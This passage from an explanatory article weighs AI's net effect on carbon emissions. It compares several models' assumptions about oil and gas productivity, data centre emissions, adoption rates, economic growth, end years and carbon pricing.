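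Renewables would need a productivity gain four to five times as large as the one in oil and gas just to keep emissions level. Will and Holly Alpine attribute this partly to fossil fuels' much larger share of the world's energy supply. Sierra Club's *The Hidden AI Carbon Emissions That Aren’t Being Counted* explains that the same percentage gain therefore adds more output in fossil fuels than in renewables.

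The American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry trade association, told Axios that its members are producing more energy while cutting emissions through better technology. That may be true of wells and refineries, but most of the carbon dioxide from oil comes from customers burning it. Brian Janous, who worked with Holly Alpine at Microsoft and now develops data centres, made the better objection that clean technology will prevail anyway. If drivers are switching to electric cars regardless of the price of oil, fewer of them will burn more oil when it gets cheaper.

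The model also leaves out breakthroughs that AI might bring, such as fusion power or batteries that store energy for weeks. Michael Lazarus of the Stockholm Environment Institute, who advised the team, told Axios he did not know how anyone could model these. Leaving them out makes the result less favourable to AI, although Sterman's nuclear test suggests that a breakthrough would not necessarily save much.

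In *At least for now, AI is making climate change worse*, an interview with Holly Alpine and Chepeliev, Roberts (2026) asked whether the model undercounts AI's help for renewables, and whether other suppliers would replace Microsoft if it stopped serving oil companies. The second question matters for judging Microsoft but doesn't affect the total, which covers AI in the industry regardless of who sells it.

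The most serious challenge to the higher estimate comes from another model, in which Wilson and colleagues tested the effect of digital technology making unconventional oil and gas 10 per cent cheaper to extract and enlarging conventional reserves by 3 per cent. They saw only marginal effects up to 2050 and left the change out of their final scenarios. They assumed much smaller gains than Goldman Sachs estimated for American oil, which may explain much of the difference. The two models also represent markets differently, and the higher estimate deserves caution until someone tests the same productivity gains in both.

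### Assumptions that separate the models

The models differ more in their assumptions about what else changes than in their estimates of what AI applications can do. Adding other assumptions to the IEA's figure one at a time shows this.

| Assumption added | Running total for 2035, million tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| Everyone adopts existing AI applications | −1,400 |
| Data centres emit 350 million tonnes | −1,050 |
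| Only half of the adoption happens | −350 |
| AI makes the world economy 1 per cent larger, and emissions rise in proportion | 0 |
| AI makes oil and gas cheaper, at the low end of the Alpines' range | +470 |

The order of the rows is arbitrary, and the last two overlap somewhat because cheaper energy helps an economy grow. The figures also come from models with different baselines. Even so, the example shows that a net saving can disappear without any extreme assumption. It can just as easily remain if adoption is nearly complete, or if most of the extra growth is in services that use little energy.

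The choice of end year matters almost as much. The IEA and Stern and colleagues stop in 2035, before extra growth has had much time to build up. In Ye and colleagues' slower AI case, annual growth in 2100 is 0.3 percentage points higher than without AI. A gap of that size every year would make an economy 3 per cent larger after ten years and 25 per cent larger after 75. Applications can also improve over that time, but they have to keep cutting emissions per unit of output just to offset the extra growth.

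Climate policy can stop economic growth from raising emissions. Sterman assumed no new policies, and Ye and colleagues' main results assume a low carbon price, which started at $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises by 2.5 per cent a year to about $43 in 2100. Under a binding limit on emissions, growth from AI would make the limit harder to meet but would not add to total emissions. When Ye and colleagues required warming to stay below two degrees, climate costs offset about 11 per cent of AI's economic gains in the slower case, compared with roughly a fifth under the low carbon price.
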